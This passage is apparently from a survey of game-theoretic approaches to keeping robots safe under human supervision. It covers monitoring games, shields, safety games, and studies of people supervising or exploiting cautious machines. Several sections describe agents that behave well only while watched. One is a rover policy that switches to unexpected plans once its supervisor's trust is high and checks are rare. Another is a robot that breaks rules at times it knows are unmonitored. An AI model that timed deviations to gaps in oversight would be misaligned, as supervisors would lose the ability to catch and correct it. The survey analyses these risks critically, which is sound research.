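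The assumption is hard to meet when policies can randomise. In a single task, a robot that runs the risky plan with probability p breaks the rule with probability p, so no positive η covers every value of p. In a finite game, designers can avoid this by comparing only deterministic joint policies that depend on the current state alone. There are finitely many of these, and with a shared reward at least one of them is optimal.

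The proof also doesn't account for discounting. A violation at step t lowers the total by λγᵗ, not by λ, so the threshold can be too low when violations come late. Suppose both oversight costs are 0.1, γ is 0.99 and η is 1, which puts the threshold at 20. The agent can prevent an accident only by asking at every step forever, with the human overseeing each time, which lowers the total by 20. If it plays, an accident follows ten steps later and the game ends. With a penalty of 21, the accident lowers the total by 21 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 19, so the best joint policy is unsafe. Defining η as a discounted probability of violation would repair the proof but raise the threshold.

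### When more autonomy does not harm the human

Overman and Bayati's Theorem 1 concerns an agent that stops asking. It applies to *Markov potential games*, in which a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy:

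- agent's value = Φ + U_agent(human's policy)
- human's value = Φ + U_human(agent's policy)

The *ask-burden condition* requires that the human's remainder, U_human, does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in a state. This rules out cases where more requests would raise the remainder. Under these two assumptions, if such a switch does not lower the agent's own value, it does not lower the human's value either.

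In the proof, the human's policy stays the same, so the switch leaves U_agent unchanged. Φ therefore changes by as much as the agent's value and cannot have fallen. The ask-burden condition ensures that U_human has not fallen either. The human's value is the sum of Φ and U_human, so it has not fallen.

A shared reward satisfies both assumptions because both remainders are zero. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human can correct the system only by shutting it down and requests lower only the human's reward. In that version, the proposed action must be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. The tray example fails this condition because the action saves the robot effort but harms a supervisor who objects.

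The monitoring game cannot be a potential game, because every finite potential game has an equilibrium in pure strategies and the delivery robot's game with an objecting supervisor has none. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover the conflict that Zahedi and colleagues describe. A weaker version allows each player's reward to differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, but the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 points, twice the loss from a violation in the one-step example.

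Theorem 1 also compares playing only with asking, not with a safe outcome. If the human in the one-step example always trusts, the agent raises the shared reward from −21 to −20 by switching from asking to playing. Neither player is worse off, but the unsafe action runs in both cases.

### Staying safe on the way to an equilibrium

Agents often have to act before they have found their equilibrium, and a strategy that is safe at the end may follow many that were not. *Control barrier functions* address this for systems that move continuously. They describe the safe set by a function g(x) of the system's state x, which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The controller must then satisfy

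dg/dt ≤ −αg(x),

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, g is far below zero and may rise quickly. At the boundary, g is zero and may not rise at all.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still, so g is 1 minus the distance in metres. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 4 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1.25 metres away. At 1 metre it must stop approaching. If the robot starts in the safe set, a controller that always satisfies the condition and varies smoothly enough will keep it there.

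Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, use this condition to keep several players safe while they search for a generalised equilibrium. The most common search methods guarantee that players meet a shared constraint at the equilibrium, but not on the way there. Another method adds a cost that grows steeply near the constraint's boundary, but this moves the equilibrium the players are following.

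In Meng and colleagues' method, each player continuously adjusts its decision to lower its own cost, and adds a correction that steers it away from the constraint's boundary. The size of the correction depends on the weight the player gives the constraint. A small optimisation problem sets each weight at every moment so that the combined corrections satisfy the barrier condition and are no larger than necessary. Neighbouring players exchange information about their weights until all the weights are equal.

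The common price selects one kind of generalised equilibrium, which addresses the problem of who bears the burden. In an electricity market, for example, every participant faces the same price for the shared resource. Meng and colleagues prove that the players stay within the constraints throughout and converge to that equilibrium. They also extend the method to players who know only their neighbours' decisions, and to players who control a higher derivative of their position, such as acceleration.

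The players must start inside the safe set and be able to communicate through a connected network. Their cost functions must be convex and meet a further condition that makes the equilibrium unique, and the constraints must be linear. The guarantee also relies on every player following the method, which a person walking past a robot would not do. The method covers decisions that vary continuously, such as speeds and positions, so it does not apply directly to a choice between carrying two things on one tray and making two trips. Meng and colleagues tested it only in numerical simulations.

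### Strategies that win against every opponent

When choices are discrete, researchers often model a robot and its surroundings as a *game on a graph*. Each point of the graph is a state, and the players take turns moving a token along its edges. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) defines a *safety objective* as keeping the token within a given set of states forever. A *reachability objective* is to bring the token to a target at least once. A *winning strategy* achieves the player's objective whatever the opponent does, so a robot with a winning strategy for safety meets the standard of sure safety.

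For safety, a computer can find the states from which the robot can win by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. Mark any state where the opponent can move into a lost state, and any state where all the robot's moves lead to lost states.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. From each of them, the robot has at least one move that keeps it in this region, and it wins by always choosing such a move. This strategy needs no memory or randomness. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) notes that both players in turn-based safety or reachability games have optimal strategies of this kind.

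When players move simultaneously, a player may need to randomise to win. Suppose a robot and a person each choose a side of a corridor at the same time. If they choose the same side, the robot waits and tries again. Otherwise it gets past. A robot that always chooses left could be blocked forever by a person who also always chooses left. A robot that tosses a coin each time gets past with probability one, although an endless run of blocked attempts is still possible. This is called *almost-sure winning*.

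If choosing the same side causes a collision, tossing a coin still gives the robot a 50% chance of staying safe in one attempt, while a predictable choice gives it no chance against an adversary. A player in a simultaneous game may therefore need to randomise to have the best chance of staying safe. Randomising can reduce an unavoidable danger, but it can't create a guarantee where none exists, because a player who can stay safe with probability one in a finite game can also stay safe in every possible play.

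Whether teammates can randomise together also affects how likely they are to reach a goal. In Brice and colleagues' example of two robots at a guarded door, robots that each toss their own coin can get arbitrarily close to certain success but never reach it. If they could both see the same coin, they would use it to choose which of them tries to cross, so they would never collide and would get through with probability one.

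Players with safety objectives can be in an equilibrium where some of them fail, because those players could not succeed by changing only their own strategies. Alluwaym and colleagues note that designers usually want an equilibrium in which chosen players succeed. For turn-based safety games, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete if players do not randomise, so no known method is fast on every large case. Alluwaym and colleagues also show that randomness can replace memory. In one example, six players stand in a circle and pass a token to a neighbour. Three want it to leave their own neighbourhood, and the other three want it to stay in theirs. Without memory or randomness, no set of strategies is an equilibrium from every starting position, but one exists if the players randomise.

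### Equilibria that nobody can spoil for free

A Nash equilibrium does not protect against a player who can harm others without lowering its own payoff. Suppose a robot has finished its deliveries and can park beside the exit or in front of it. Its payoff is the same in both places, so parking beside the exit can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but nothing stops the robot from blocking the door.

A *secure equilibrium* excludes such cases. In *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Mizuno, Takata and Seki, 2025), each player cares first about their own result and, if that is unchanged, prefers outcomes in which others do worse. No player in a secure equilibrium can gain in either sense by deviating. The other players usually have to maintain the equilibrium by retaliating with strategies that make the deviation unprofitable. Earlier researchers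 proved that a secure equilibrium exists in every turn-based game of the type that Mizuno and colleagues study, but finding one in which particular players win is harder.

A player that cannot do harm alone might be able to do it with others. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) studies *strong secure equilibria*, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without harming at least one of its own members. He argues that they are a suitable model for safe protocols among agents that do not trust one another.

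Neither concept solves the problem of the tray. The robot uses the tray to save effort, not out of spite, and both kinds of secure equilibrium still allow players to put their own payoff first. They protect a supervisor from sabotage that leaves the robot's payoff unchanged, but a supervisor who objects needs protection from a shortcut that increases the robot's payoff.

### Doing one's best without a guarantee

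Sometimes a robot has no winning strategy for its task. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, give the example of a robot arm that has to grasp a bin while a person can keep moving the bin away. A planner that accepts only winning strategies would produce no plan, even though the person may not want to interfere.

Muvvala and colleagues propose that a robot interacting with a person use *admissible* strategies. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well against every possible behaviour of the person and does better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. They prove that admissible strategies always exist in their games, though the robot may have to remember what has happened so far. The robot doesn't need to know the person's goals or assume that the person is rational.

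An admissible strategy can risk failure even when the robot could guarantee success. Suppose a long route to the goal always takes 10 steps, while a shortcut takes 2 if the person moves aside and otherwise traps the robot forever. The shortcut is admissible because it is better when the person cooperates. Muvvala and colleagues define an *admissible winning* strategy, which must also keep success guaranteed whenever the robot can guarantee it. This rules out the shortcut but still lets the arm try for the bin, because the arm could not guarantee success there anyway.

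The delivery robot's risky plan is admissible too, since it has the lowest cost when nobody observes. Suppose the designers count any plan that breaks the supervisor's rules as a failure to reach the goal. The risky plan is still admissible, because it has a lower cost with a supervisor who accepts the tray. But the safe plan guarantees success with every supervisor, so an admissible winning strategy must choose it, and the protection comes from the designers' definition of success rather than from admissibility.

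The formal definition of an admissible strategy compares strategies only by the robot's total cost of reaching its goal, so harm to people counts only if the designers build it into the task. Popular accounts can obscure this. *Making Robot-Human Interactions Safer*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes an admissible strategy as one that accomplishes as much of the task as possible while minimising potential harm, including to people.

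Lahijanian's group has also worked with *regret*, the difference between the cost of a choice and the lowest cost that was possible in hindsight. In *Let's Collaborate* (2022), a robot builds an arch near a person who might help or interfere. If it treats the person as an adversary, it always builds the arch far away. Suppose this has a cost of 10, while starting nearby has a cost of 4 if the person helps and 14 if the person interferes, because the robot then has to move away and start again. Building far away has the lower worst-case cost, but its regret is 6 if the person would have helped. Starting nearby has a regret of at most 4, so a robot that minimises its largest possible regret starts nearby and gives the person a chance to help.

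The regret method still guarantees that the robot completes its task. However, according to *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023), the robot must keep track of the person's past actions, which causes major computational problems. In laboratory tests that ASME describes, people blocked the robots, which paused or moved away to finish their tasks.

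### Filters on policies that sample their actions

A robot that learns its behaviour can still take actions that its designers tried to train it to avoid. Many learned policies score each action, turn the scores into probabilities and draw an action at random. The usual conversion, *softmax*, makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action's score. This value is positive for any finite score, so every action has some chance of being chosen. If the safe plan scores 10 points above the risky plan, the robot still runs the risky plan about once in 22,000 tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, it has about a 99% chance of doing so at least once.

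The designers could make the robot always take the action with the highest score. Overman and Bayati evaluated their gridworld agents this way and recorded no violations. This removes accidents caused by sampling, but the highest-scoring action may itself be unsafe in a situation that training did not cover.

Zero risk therefore usually requires a filter outside the policy, also called a *shield*. The filter checks each action the policy proposes against a model of the system or a list of forbidden actions. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, for example with the closest safe alternative. In the delivery example, the filter would contain the standards of every supervisor on the list and reject any plan that breaks one of them. The robot would then never carry the tray, even if the policy gave that action a positive probability.

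The filter has to account for what could happen after each action. A car driving fast towards a corner breaks no rule until someone steps out, and by then it may be too late to brake. A filter for a game on a graph should therefore block every move that leaves the winning region, not just moves that lead directly to an unsafe state. A control barrier function does the same for continuous motion by limiting a robot's speed before it reaches the boundary.

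With several robots, an action can be safe or unsafe depending on what the others do. Two robots may each be allowed to enter a narrow doorway and still collide there. Kushwaha and colleagues describe central filters that check the robots' joint action, and others that divide the checking among several shields. A central filter must receive every robot's proposal before any of them moves, which may be impractical for a large fleet.

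They also point out that shields depend on outside knowledge, such as a model of how the system moves, a predefined safe set or a person who can intervene. If that knowledge is wrong, the shield may let a harmful action through. A shield that is too strict can make the agent overcautious, because the agent never experiences some of the states it could have handled. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the policy becomes safer. That might suit a designer who accepts a small probability of harm, but a policy that still samples with softmax would lose the guarantee once the shield was removed.

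## Simulations of people who adapt to cautious machines

A filter, a ban on risky plans and a maximin strategy can all make a machine predictably cautious. People who meet such a machine every day may learn that it always gives way and start taking risks they wouldn't take with another person. If enough of them do, the machine's caution could lead to more accidents.

*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models this effect in drivers who share the road with automated cars. The drivers don't supervise the cars, so nobody checks the cars' plans.

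### Separate tables for reward and risk

In each encounter, a person and a machine each choose to be cautious or aggressive, possibly at random, and keep to that choice throughout. Every combination of choices has an expected reward for each side and a probability of a crash. People know only their own rewards, while the machines also know the crash risk because they can pool data from many encounters. Zhang and colleagues justify this difference by noting that one person's experience is a poor guide to rare events, and that people who crash may drop out of the population.

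The numbers come from a simulation of two cars on a narrow paved road bordered by gravel. Two cautious cars slow down and both stay on the paving. If only one is cautious, it keeps a safety distance that forces it onto the gravel at very low speed, while the other takes the middle of the road at full speed. Two aggressive cars both drive fast on the paving. Random disturbances push cars off course, and a fast car that strays onto the gravel may crash. It also has to slow down and accelerate again, which uses fuel. The reward is the distance travelled minus the cost of fuel. The simulation leaves out collisions between the cars.

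In one setting, called Type A, the results are as follows, with the person's reward first, then the machine's, then the probability that either car crashes:

| | Machine cautious | Machine aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cautious** | 65.51, 65.51; 0.00078 | 17.93, 96.80; 0.00109 |
| **Person aggressive** | 96.80, 17.93; 0.00109 | −69.23, −69.23; 0.00147 |

Against a cautious machine, aggression earns a person 31 points more than caution. Against an aggressive machine, it earns 87 points less.

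Zhang and colleagues use three models of how people change their behaviour:

- In *replicator dynamics*, people copy others who are earning more.
- In *Brown–Nash–von Neumann dynamics*, people switch to a behaviour that earns more than the population's average.
- In *Smith dynamics*, people compare the two behaviours directly, and switch faster when the difference is larger.

The main simulation gives the three models equal weight. In all three, people shift towards whichever behaviour currently has the higher payoff, so the models differ in speed but lead to the same long-run result. The one exception is that copying cannot revive a behaviour nobody uses, so the population must start with some people using each behaviour.

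### Three policies in Type A

Let q be the probability that the machine is cautious. A person then expects:

- from caution: 65.51q + 17.93(1 − q)
- from aggression: 96.80q − 69.23(1 − q)

These are equal when q is about 0.736. People become more aggressive if machines are cautious more often than that, and more cautious if machines are cautious less often.

A machine that is always cautious therefore ends up among people who are always aggressive. If 90% of people are cautious at first, the crash risk rises from 0.00081 to 0.00109 per encounter.

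In the mixed equilibrium, both sides are cautious with probability 0.736, and the crash risk is

0.736² × 0.00078 + 2 × 0.736 × 0.264 × 0.00109 + 0.264² × 0.00147 ≈ 0.00095.

Under the policy that Zhang and colleagues propose, the machine is also cautious 73.6% of the time in the long run, but it keeps every person cautious. The risk is then

0.736 × 0.00078 + 0.264 × 0.00109 ≈ 0.00086.

Zhang and colleagues show this comparison in graphs. The numbers here and in the rest of the discussion of their model are calculated from their published table, unless the text attributes them to the paper.

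| Machine's policy | People cautious | Machine cautious | Crash risk | Person's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 100% | 0.00109 | 96.80 | 17.93 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 74% | 74% | 0.00095 | 52.94 | 52.94 |
| Proposed policy | 100% | 74% | 0.00086 | 52.94 | 73.78 |

The proposed policy has the lowest risk and the highest total reward, but people earn 45% less under it than when they exploit a cautious machine.

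When the machine is cautious exactly 73.6% of the time, people have no reason to prefer caution, so the machine adjusts its behaviour to theirs. In the published simulation, it lowers its probability of caution by one percentage point for every point people fall short of the target. If 90% of people are cautious and the target is 100%, the machine is cautious 63.6% of the time, which makes caution more advantageous for people. The machine returns to 73.6% as people reach the target.

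This is commitment with the roles of the monitoring game reversed, because the machine commits to random aggression and people comply. The result is not an equilibrium, since a machine that maximised only its own reward would always be aggressive towards people who always give way.

The adjustment also protects against errors in the threshold. Suppose the designers set it at 0.77 instead of 0.736. A machine that kept to that rate would make everyone aggressive, and the risk would be 0.00118, higher than under constant caution. With the adjustment, about 97% of people would stay cautious and the risk would be 0.00087. But the machines need an accurate count of cautious people.

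### Encounters in which constant caution is safest

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four types of encounter. In Types A and B, the total reward is highest when both sides are cautious, and in Types C and D when exactly one is. In Types A and C, the crash risk is lowest when both are cautious, and in Types B and D when exactly one is. By changing the speeds, the disturbances and the price of fuel on the same narrow road, they produced numbers for all four. The table gives crashes per 10,000 encounters in the long run:

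| Type and example | Always cautious | Mixed equilibrium | Lowest-risk version of the proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 10.9 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 13.4 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| C: changing lanes | 7.3 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| D: changing lanes at high speed | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

In Types B and D, constant caution is as safe as any other policy. The safest combination in these types is one cautious car and one aggressive one, because two cautious cars spend longer in a dangerous place or slow down in fast traffic, and people produce this combination when they exploit a cautious machine by driving aggressively. In Type C, constant caution is within 0.3% of the safest policy.

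An always-aggressive machine would produce it too, by making people always cautious. Since the tables are symmetric, the risk and the total reward would be the same, so a designer who looked only at totals would have no reason to prefer either machine. But people would get a very different share. In Type B, they earn 68.70 per encounter with the cautious machine and −0.05 with the aggressive one.

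The mixed equilibrium has the highest risk of the three in Types B, C and D, which supports Zahedi and colleagues' view that it is the wrong solution, though for a different reason. The 2022 abstract claims better trade-offs than both older methods. The version Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 claims only that the older methods "can have worse safety and performance trade-offs", which fits the results for the four types better.

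### Total risk and each person's risk

For Type A, the policy with the lowest total risk is aggressive about a quarter of the time. Removing that aggression would increase the long-run number of crashes by 26%, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine never to take a risky action.

The support argument still holds, because it applies only when some plan is safe whatever people do. No such plan exists on this road, because two cautious cars still crash in 0.078% of encounters. The designers can only choose among different probabilities of a crash. But Type A shows that a machine that always chooses the safer action can increase the total risk if people respond by becoming more aggressive.

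In a million encounters, the proposed policy prevents about 310 crashes by keeping people cautious and causes about 82 by making the machine aggressive. The net saving is 228, but the benefits and the harms don't fall on the same people:

| Crash risk per encounter | Always-cautious machines | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| For a person who is cautious | 0.00078 | 0.00086 |
| For a person who is aggressive | 0.00109 | 0.00119 |

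The risk rises in both rows, and the total falls only because people move from the second row to the first. The proposed policy exposes someone who would have been cautious anyway to about 10% more risk per encounter in order to get other people to drive cautiously. If the safety standard were a cap of 0.0008 per encounter for anyone who drives cautiously, constant caution would meet it and the proposed policy would not.

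Whether total risk falls depends on how many people would exploit a cautious machine. If a fixed share of people would never do so, and that share exceeds 73.6%, always-cautious machines have the lower total risk as well. This is the same figure as the threshold for the machine's caution. The case for random aggression therefore holds only if more than about a quarter of people eventually become aggressive.

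### What the people in the model ignore

People in the model respond to lost time and fuel, but not to the risk of a crash. With an always-cautious machine, aggression earns a person 31.29 points and adds 0.00031 to the crash risk. That is worthwhile only if the person would lose less than about 101,000 points in a crash, or roughly 1,500 times the reward from an encounter in which both sides are cautious. If such an encounter took ten seconds, this would equal the reward from about four hours of driving.

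Most people would surely give up four hours to avoid a serious crash. If they knew the risk and weighed it, they would stay cautious with an always-cautious machine, and the risk would be 0.00078, lower than under the proposed policy. But the difference is about three crashes in 10,000 encounters, and a driver could easily go years without noticing it. Telling people about the risk might therefore reduce it more than random aggression would, if they believed the warning and acted on it.

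The assumption that people are short-sighted matters less in a very large population, because one person's behaviour has no effect on how machines behave later. Even a far-sighted person would therefore exploit a cautious machine unless they cared about the crash risk or about other people. All three models of adaptation also assume that people pursue their own reward, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

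Symmetric payoffs are a more serious simplification. A driver in a hurry might gain 120 points instead of 96.80 from pushing past a cautious machine. To keep that driver cautious, the machine would have to be aggressive 38% of the time instead of 26%. Since it cannot identify which drivers are in a hurry, it would have to be this aggressive with everyone, and the risk would rise to 0.00090.

The simulations allow only two behaviours, each fixed for the whole encounter, so a machine cannot start cautiously and hold its position only against a driver who pushes in. If it could, cautious people would never meet an aggressive machine. Zhang and colleagues list both restrictions as limitations, and also note that rewards and risks may change over time.

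People may also adapt to the machine's attempts to influence them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which an automated car used an existing game-theoretic method to make drivers slow down. The method worked at first, but drivers passed the car more often over repeated encounters. The experiments did not test Zhang and colleagues' policy, which reacts to such changes.

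### Pedestrians and the car that always yields

A fully cautious car may make no progress on a street busy with pedestrians. If it stops for anyone who steps out in front of it, every pedestrian has a reason to do so. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models an encounter between a car and a pedestrian as a game called *Sequential Chicken*. The two approach the same point along lines of squares, and on each turn they simultaneously choose to move one square or two. Both lose a lot of utility if they crash and a little for every turn of delay. A computer works backwards from the crossing point, treating each pair of positions as a small game of Chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions that could come next.

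In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. If only one slows down, the other goes first. Fox and colleagues conclude that, when each side can signal only through its position, optimal play by both must include some chance of a collision. Without that threat, the pedestrian would never need to yield.

How often the car must go ahead to make a pedestrian yield depends on how bad a collision is for the pedestrian compared with a delay. Suppose yielding delays the pedestrian by one second, and going ahead does the pedestrian no harm unless the car goes ahead too. A pedestrian who finds the resulting collision as bad as a million seconds of delay should yield if the car goes ahead more than once in a million encounters. If the penalty is only as bad as three seconds of delay, the car has to go ahead more than one time in three.

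Attempts to measure this value have produced wildly different results:

- Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, had pairs of people walk towards the same point in a laboratory. In the 14 usable trials, a collision counted for about as much as half a turn's delay, and a turn lasted 0.09 seconds.
- Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, used virtual reality. People crossed ahead of a car that slowed to no less than 15 km/h in only 18 of 185 encounters, and ahead of a small vehicle that slowed to 4 km/h in 30 of 88. The best fit gave saving time no value at all.
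- Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a real vehicle with 27 people, who each crossed 20 times. The best fit was three seconds.

The real vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and an operator on board could stop it at any time. The three-second figure may therefore reflect discomfort at a close approach more than fear of injury. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. A designer who used the three-second figure on a public road would greatly overstate how often the car needs to push ahead.

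A collision also harms a pedestrian far more than a car. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, report that the weaker side yields more often when the harms are unequal. In the mixed equilibrium of one-round Chicken, by contrast, a heavier crash penalty for one driver makes the other swerve more. The difference probably comes from how their model chooses among equilibria. It starts from an equal mixture of them and then applies fictitious play. If the northbound driver's crash payoff is −100 and the southbound driver's is −10, this procedure ends with no crashes, but the northbound driver, who has more to lose, always swerves while the southbound driver always goes straight.

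### Milder penalties than a collision

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical. They propose that cars instead use milder but more frequent penalties, such as horns, jets of water and video billboards that draw attention to people who block the way. A car can aim these penalties at people who push in front of it, so cautious pedestrians need not bear any extra risk.

They prefer the car to enter the pedestrian's personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall put at 0.45 to 1.2 metres. This makes the pedestrian uncomfortable but does not hurt them. By their own geometry, this leaves little room for error. At some distances, the car can still brake but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way. Closer in, neither can prevent a collision, and for a car moving at walking speed, they match this zone to Hall's personal space. The car would therefore have to slow down further,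 or pass to one side, before it came close enough to cause discomfort.

Even a harmless penalty can count as unsafe in the monitoring game's sense, because many pedestrians would object to a car that frightens them on purpose. Camara and Fox acknowledge that the legal status of even small deliberate penalties is unclear, and that a court might treat a programmed collision as premeditated. The Law Commissions of England and Scotland have asked in a consultation whether automated vehicles should ever "edge through" pedestrians. The consultation caused heated argument, according to Highways Magazine's *driverless car consultation sparks debate*.

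## Studies of how people supervise machines and exploit their caution

The drivers in Zhang and colleagues' simulations become more aggressive whenever aggression benefits them. Real people may take a long time to notice such an opportunity, or may not want to take it. Similarly, the trust boundary helps only supervisors who can find it and who keep to it once the robot seems reliable.

### Finding the right amount of monitoring

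Zahedi and colleagues asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine an hour in which they could watch a robot or earn money by grading exam papers. The students saw their payoffs for each activity under the robot's safe plan and its risky plan, and knew that the robot might follow the risky plan if they watched too little. They divided the hour between watching and grading, learned how well they had done, and repeated the exercise four more times.

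The best choice was to watch for 32.7% of the hour, or just under 20 minutes, the shortest time that kept the robot on the safe plan. In the first trial, 5 students came close to this figure by working from the payoffs. Another 18 watched longer than they needed to. The other 9 watched too little and earned less, because the robot ran the risky plan. By the last two trials, few students watched for less than 15 minutes or more than 45, but their choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.0052).

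That test counts cautious and reckless errors alike, although their consequences are very different. A student who watches for 25 minutes gives up five minutes of grading, while one who watches for 15 gets an unsafe robot. Anyone unsure of the robot's costs has reason to watch for longer than the boundary, so some of the distance from the optimum may reflect sensible caution.

How students searched for a better strategy is more worrying. Fifteen earned a lot on average but kept changing their strategy, and they lost heavily when they watched so little that the robot took the risky plan. Five others stayed a little above the boundary and made only small changes. Failed attempts lost only points in the simulation, but with a real robot each one would have let a violation through.

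### Following advice

Of 31 students, 24 said they would use software that suggested the best strategy. Zahedi and colleagues tested such advice on 26 other students, in two groups of 13. Each student supervised a simulated delivery robot for seven rounds. The robot's safe plan took 29 steps and its risky plan took 22. At any step, the student could stop watching and label images for points instead. The researchers told one group that the robot would behave safely if the student watched for at least 10 steps, and that students were free to ignore this advice.

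| What happened in a round | Points |
|---|---|
| Student watched throughout, robot ran the safe plan | 0 |
| Student labelled images throughout | +200 |
| Student labelled images for part of the round | 200 × share of steps left |
| Student watched too little, robot ran the risky plan | −200 |
| Student watched enough, but robot ran the risky plan because of the previous round | −40 |

Watching for exactly 10 steps earned 131 points, or about 79 cents on top of a $5 fee. Each extra step lost about 7 points, but stopping one step too early could bring the 200-point penalty.

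Averaged over all rounds, the two groups watched for significantly different lengths of time (p = 0.0145), and the group with advice stayed closer to 10 steps. In the final round, students without advice still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.004), but those with advice did not (p = 0.279). These are one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, but doubling the p-values to allow for both directions would not change which results are significant.

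The comparison between the groups is good evidence that people use a simple recommendation. The non-significant result (0.279) is much weaker evidence that they reach the optimum, because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. With 13 people, a test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

Neither study shows that the recommended rate would deter a real robot. The robot followed a script whose threshold came from the same calculation as the advice, so the advice was bound to be right. The stakes were also small. In the monitoring game, the supervisor's largest loss is the blame for an unseen violation, but a student who lost 200 points lost $1.20, and a negative score did not reduce the fee.

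The students also never randomised. They chose a block of time, and the robot responded to its length. In the monitoring game, by contrast, the robot picks its plan without knowing whether the supervisor will look. If a real supervisor always watched the first 10 steps and then left, a robot that knew this could plan to break the rules at step 15 without being seen.

### Trust and monitoring

People who supervise the same robot for a long time may watch it less as they come to trust it. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, used a web-based study to estimate how likely people are to monitor a robot at each level of trust. They suggest that designers could use such estimates to guard against complacency.

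A robot can also use them to decide when to stop doing what its supervisor expects. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) models a robot that chooses for each task between the plan its supervisor expects and a more efficient one that would surprise them. Trust has four levels, and it rises after an expected plan or a surprising plan that nobody watched. If the supervisor sees a surprising plan, trust is likely to fall.

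In a demonstration with a simulated Mars rover, the best policy followed the expected plan at the three lower levels of trust and the lower-cost plan at the highest level, where the supervisor was assumed to watch only 24% of the time. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected total cost of 179, compared with 416 for always following the expected plan.

The rover's policy resembles the danger that the monitoring-game paper described, in which a robot behaves well until its supervisor stops looking. Zahedi and Sreedharan avoid this danger by assuming that the robot understands the task correctly, so that its surprising plans are harmless. For designers who doubt this assumption, Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a heavy penalty for unobserved failures, which could keep the robot from building up the supervisor's complete trust. But if the supervisor has a rule that the robot's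 model leaves out, the same policy would break that rule when the supervisor was least likely to notice.

In a test of the approach, 79 students each supervised a robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for 100 extra points, but they lost 200 points if the robot failed while they were labelling. One group had the trust-aware robot. The other groups had a robot that always followed the expected plan, one that always followed the more efficient plan, or one that chose between the two with equal probability.

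On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the last round was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the randomising robot and 0.39 for the robot that always took the lower-cost plan. Trust in the trust-aware robot rose significantly between the first and last rounds, while trust in the randomising robot did not change significantly. A robot that plays a mixed strategy may therefore struggle to earn trust, even if it does what people expect half of the time.

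These comparisons exclude everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, for having seen too little of the robot. Judging by the reported statistics, this removed 15 of the 44 people in the comparison with the randomising robot. The excluded people are also the most exposed to a robot that misbehaves when nobody is watching.

Using data from the other three groups, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated how often people monitor at each level of trust:

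| Trust score | Estimated chance of monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 72% |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 64% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 52% |
| Above 0.75 | 23% |

A rate of 23% is below the 32.7% that deters the delivery robot. The robot would then run the risky plan on every task, and an objecting supervisor would miss 77% of the violations. The comparison is rough because the two tasks have different payoffs. Trust may not be the only reason for the drop, since each trust level came with its own delivery task. But if people do relax this much, someone who starts on the safe side of the boundary could cross it because the robot has behaved well.

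*How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports the same mistake among people. In its repeated trust games, one player decides how far to trust another, who can honour that trust or exploit it. The trusted players complied when they knew in advance that their partner would monitor them, and exploited their partner when they knew they would not be monitored. The partners took the compliance they saw as a sign of good character, and trusted too much when they could no longer monitor.

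Random checks partly solve this problem. If the robot can't tell which tasks the supervisor will check, its behaviour on checked tasks is a fair sample of its behaviour on the rest. But the sample only shows how the robot behaves when it might be checked, so it gives no reason to stop checking.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

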